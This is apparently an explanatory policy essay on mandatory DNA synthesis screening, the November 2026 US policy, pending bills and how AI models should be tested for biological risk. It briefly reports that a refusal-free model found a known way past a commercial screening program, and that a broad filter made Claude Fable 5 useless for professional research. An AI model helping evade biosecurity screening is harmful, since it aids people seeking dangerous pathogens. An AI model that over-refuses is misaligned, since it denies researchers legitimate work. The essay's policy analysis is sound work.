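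The DNA synthesis industry began screening orders on its own initiative. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this effort to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed how the technology could be misused. Companies were using screening software by the mid-2000s, and a group of them formed a consortium in 2009 to agree on safeguards. Membership was voluntary, so a customer turned away by one supplier could try another that didn't screen.

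### The executives' letter

On 3 June 2026, researchers, former officials and technology executives published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Three weeks later, the office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), a Georgia Democrat, published a letter in which he quoted the executives' warning to the White House science adviser.

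GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) is more careful than some of the coverage of it. The signatories note that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but they call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They see "a real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers. They add that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", since biologists had made the case for it decades earlier.

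The letter asks suppliers to keep records as well as check orders and customers. Investigators could then trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer even if it was ordered in pieces that each looked harmless. People who know their orders are traceable may also be less inclined to misuse them.

AI executives have asked Congress to regulate DNA makers. The DNA makers wanted the rules too, because careful suppliers were losing business to ones that skipped the checks. It is convenient for AI executives to ask for rules on another industry, but Anthropic has since drafted a law that would apply to itself.

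### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up a genetic sequence), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

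The rules also apply to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A new machine may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards for DNA screening software and maintain the list of sequences. Under a government rule, it will also test the software by trying to defeat it, but its AI centre, CAISI, can test a chatbot only if the developer agrees.

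The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier with both kinds of customer may choose to screen them all, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding it may not get.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, whose chatbot transcripts had alarmed the New York Times, worried that someone could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules cover only new synthesizers, not the many already in use, and that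 people can alter DNA without having it made from scratch.

### The pending DNA bills

Congress could extend the rules to everyone by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741 in the Senate), which would have the Commerce Department write binding screening rules for suppliers, whoever their customers are. The Belfer Center says these rules would cover customer checks, a regularly updated list of sequences, audits, civil penalties and a way to detect orders split between suppliers. The bill has been stuck in committee since January.

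PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) describes a related House bill, which was introduced on 31 August and is also in committee. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027. The rules would then cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as suppliers, and Commerce would have to review the rules every two years.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers who want to sell in the United States might adopt the rules in an American law without any treaty. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that bind it.

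### Why most supporters want both controls

Screening programs that look for matches to a list may miss harmful sequences newly invented by biological design tools, so AI is making an existing weakness in screening worse. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 63 agents and toxins on the main federal list, or roughly 150 once export-controlled items are included. CSIS judged in 2025 that designing a dangerous new organism was still well beyond the best AI systems, but a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals has since found a known way past one commercial screening program. CSIS wants screeners to use AI to assess what a sequence might do as well as what it resembles.

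Some attacks involve no synthetic DNA. Ricin, the poison in the Gujarat case, comes from a plant. Someone might also steal a pathogen from a laboratory or find one in nature. Such an attacker would never contact a DNA supplier, but a model's refusal might still be an obstacle.

CSIS therefore describes model safeguards and DNA screening as two choke points that each cover some of what the other misses. In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be attackers, 60 need both a chatbot's help and synthetic DNA, 20 need only the chatbot and 20 need only the DNA. If each control independently stops 80% of the attackers who need what it restricts, either one alone stops 64, and the two together stop about 90.

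Screening nevertheless has the stronger claim to come first. Its supporters don't have to show that chatbots give novices much uplift, and a supplier can see what a customer has ordered, whereas an AI developer has to guess why someone asked a question. The model can still be a useful point of control, but the case for testing it should rest on what testing would add once screening was in place, which is less than it adds today.

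### The cost to research and competition

The benefit of a mandatory review exceeds its cost if

reduction in the chance of disaster × harm from the disaster > cost of the review.

Suppose holding a model back for 30 days costs the public $2 billion in delayed benefits, and the disaster is again a $10 trillion pandemic. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the pandemic by more than one in 5,000. If the model would otherwise add a one-in-1,000 chance, the review has to remove more than a fifth of that risk. If the model would add only a one-in-ten-million chance, even a review that removed all of the added risk would not be worth $2 billion.

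Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a large enough imagined disaster can seem to justify any precaution. Still, the formula favours cheap measures. Requiring developers to disclose their sample sizes and pass marks costs almost nothing, so even a very small risk would justify it, while a compulsory delay for every new model would need a much larger risk.

Vice President JD Vance and David Sacks, a prominent critic of AI regulation, both argue that complicated rules favour big companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by applying its heaviest duties only to companies that have spent $10 billion. But a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its maker has spent. A smaller company that found a cheaper way to train an equally capable model wouldn't need a verifier, even if that model was better at virology than its rivals.

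The objection about competition with other countries is harder to answer, because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. If so, a 30-day review would use up a quarter of the closed models' lead in public releases, and a 60-day review half of it, unless foreign developers faced similar delays. Developers could still work on their next models during the review, so they would lose sales more than technical progress. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer says that the aim is to "win the race the right way". That doesn't really answer the objection, but the June executive order already allows for up to 30 days of early government access, so the administration evidently doesn't regard a delay of that length as ruinous.

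The safeguards that follow a test affect biologists more than the test itself. A broad filter kept Claude Fable 5 from being useful for professional research, and a law that frightened developers could lead them to add more filters like it. Better tests could also lead to fewer restrictions, because a developer that treats its model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out might relax some of them if a good trial found little uplift.

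### Writing weak tests into law

Even supporters of regulation might hesitate to write today's tests into law. The Belfer Center warns that standards adopted before anyone understands the risks may be too weak to protect the public or too strict for smaller companies to meet. There is an example of each in biology.

Suppose Congress had banned, in early 2025, any model that outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The law would have stopped OpenAI's o3, one of the models that brought novices no significant benefit on the main measure of the Active Site trial. Suppose instead that Congress had banned a model only if a trial of that size showed a statistically significant benefit. A model that doubled novices' odds of success would have passed about 64% of the time, because the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect.

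Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the June letter, prefers the FRONTIER Act for this reason. The act licenses organisations to do the checking and leaves the detailed technical standards out of the statute. To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan that names its benchmarks and methods and explains how they will keep pace with new models. The government must revoke the licence if advances in technology make those methods obsolete, and must review the rules for developers' frameworks every year.

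The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The bill also applies only to models designed for general use, which leaves out most biological design tools.

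Raj Panjabi, a physician who was the White House's top biosecurity official under President Biden, favors agreeing in advance on what should prompt action when evidence is uncertain. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls that in 2023 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to alert the president, and Panjabi advised him to wait. They had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and hospital data from the area showed no unusual rise in cases.

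For AI he proposes three triggers, each with a measure attached:

| Trigger | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent red-teaming before release |
| An AI-generated sequence of concern turns up in a DNA order or an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
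| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

With these, Panjabi is looking for signs that AI knowledge is turning into practical ability. A chatbot that merely answers a dangerous question would not set off any of them.

The timing in his scheme is flawed because several of the measures are needed to detect the trigger, so they have to be in place before it occurs. A supplier can't tell that AI designed a sequence unless the design tool has already marked it, and finding out whether novices can solve expert problems requires an experiment. The triggers also lack numbers. In the Cambodian case, officials could compare hospital admissions with those of earlier years, but "substantially" reducing the need for experience is open to wide interpretation.

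A law could fill both gaps by requiring the experiment without setting a pass mark for models. It might call for a laboratory trial twice a year, as METR has suggested, and state in advance how much models would have to help novices before developers had to strengthen their safeguards. Each trial would need about 640 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from Active Site's success rate. At Active Site's cost per participant, that comes to $8 million a trial, or $16 million a year. CAISI couldn't afford this on its 2026 budget, but the annual cost is less than 0.5% of what the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI development in a year.
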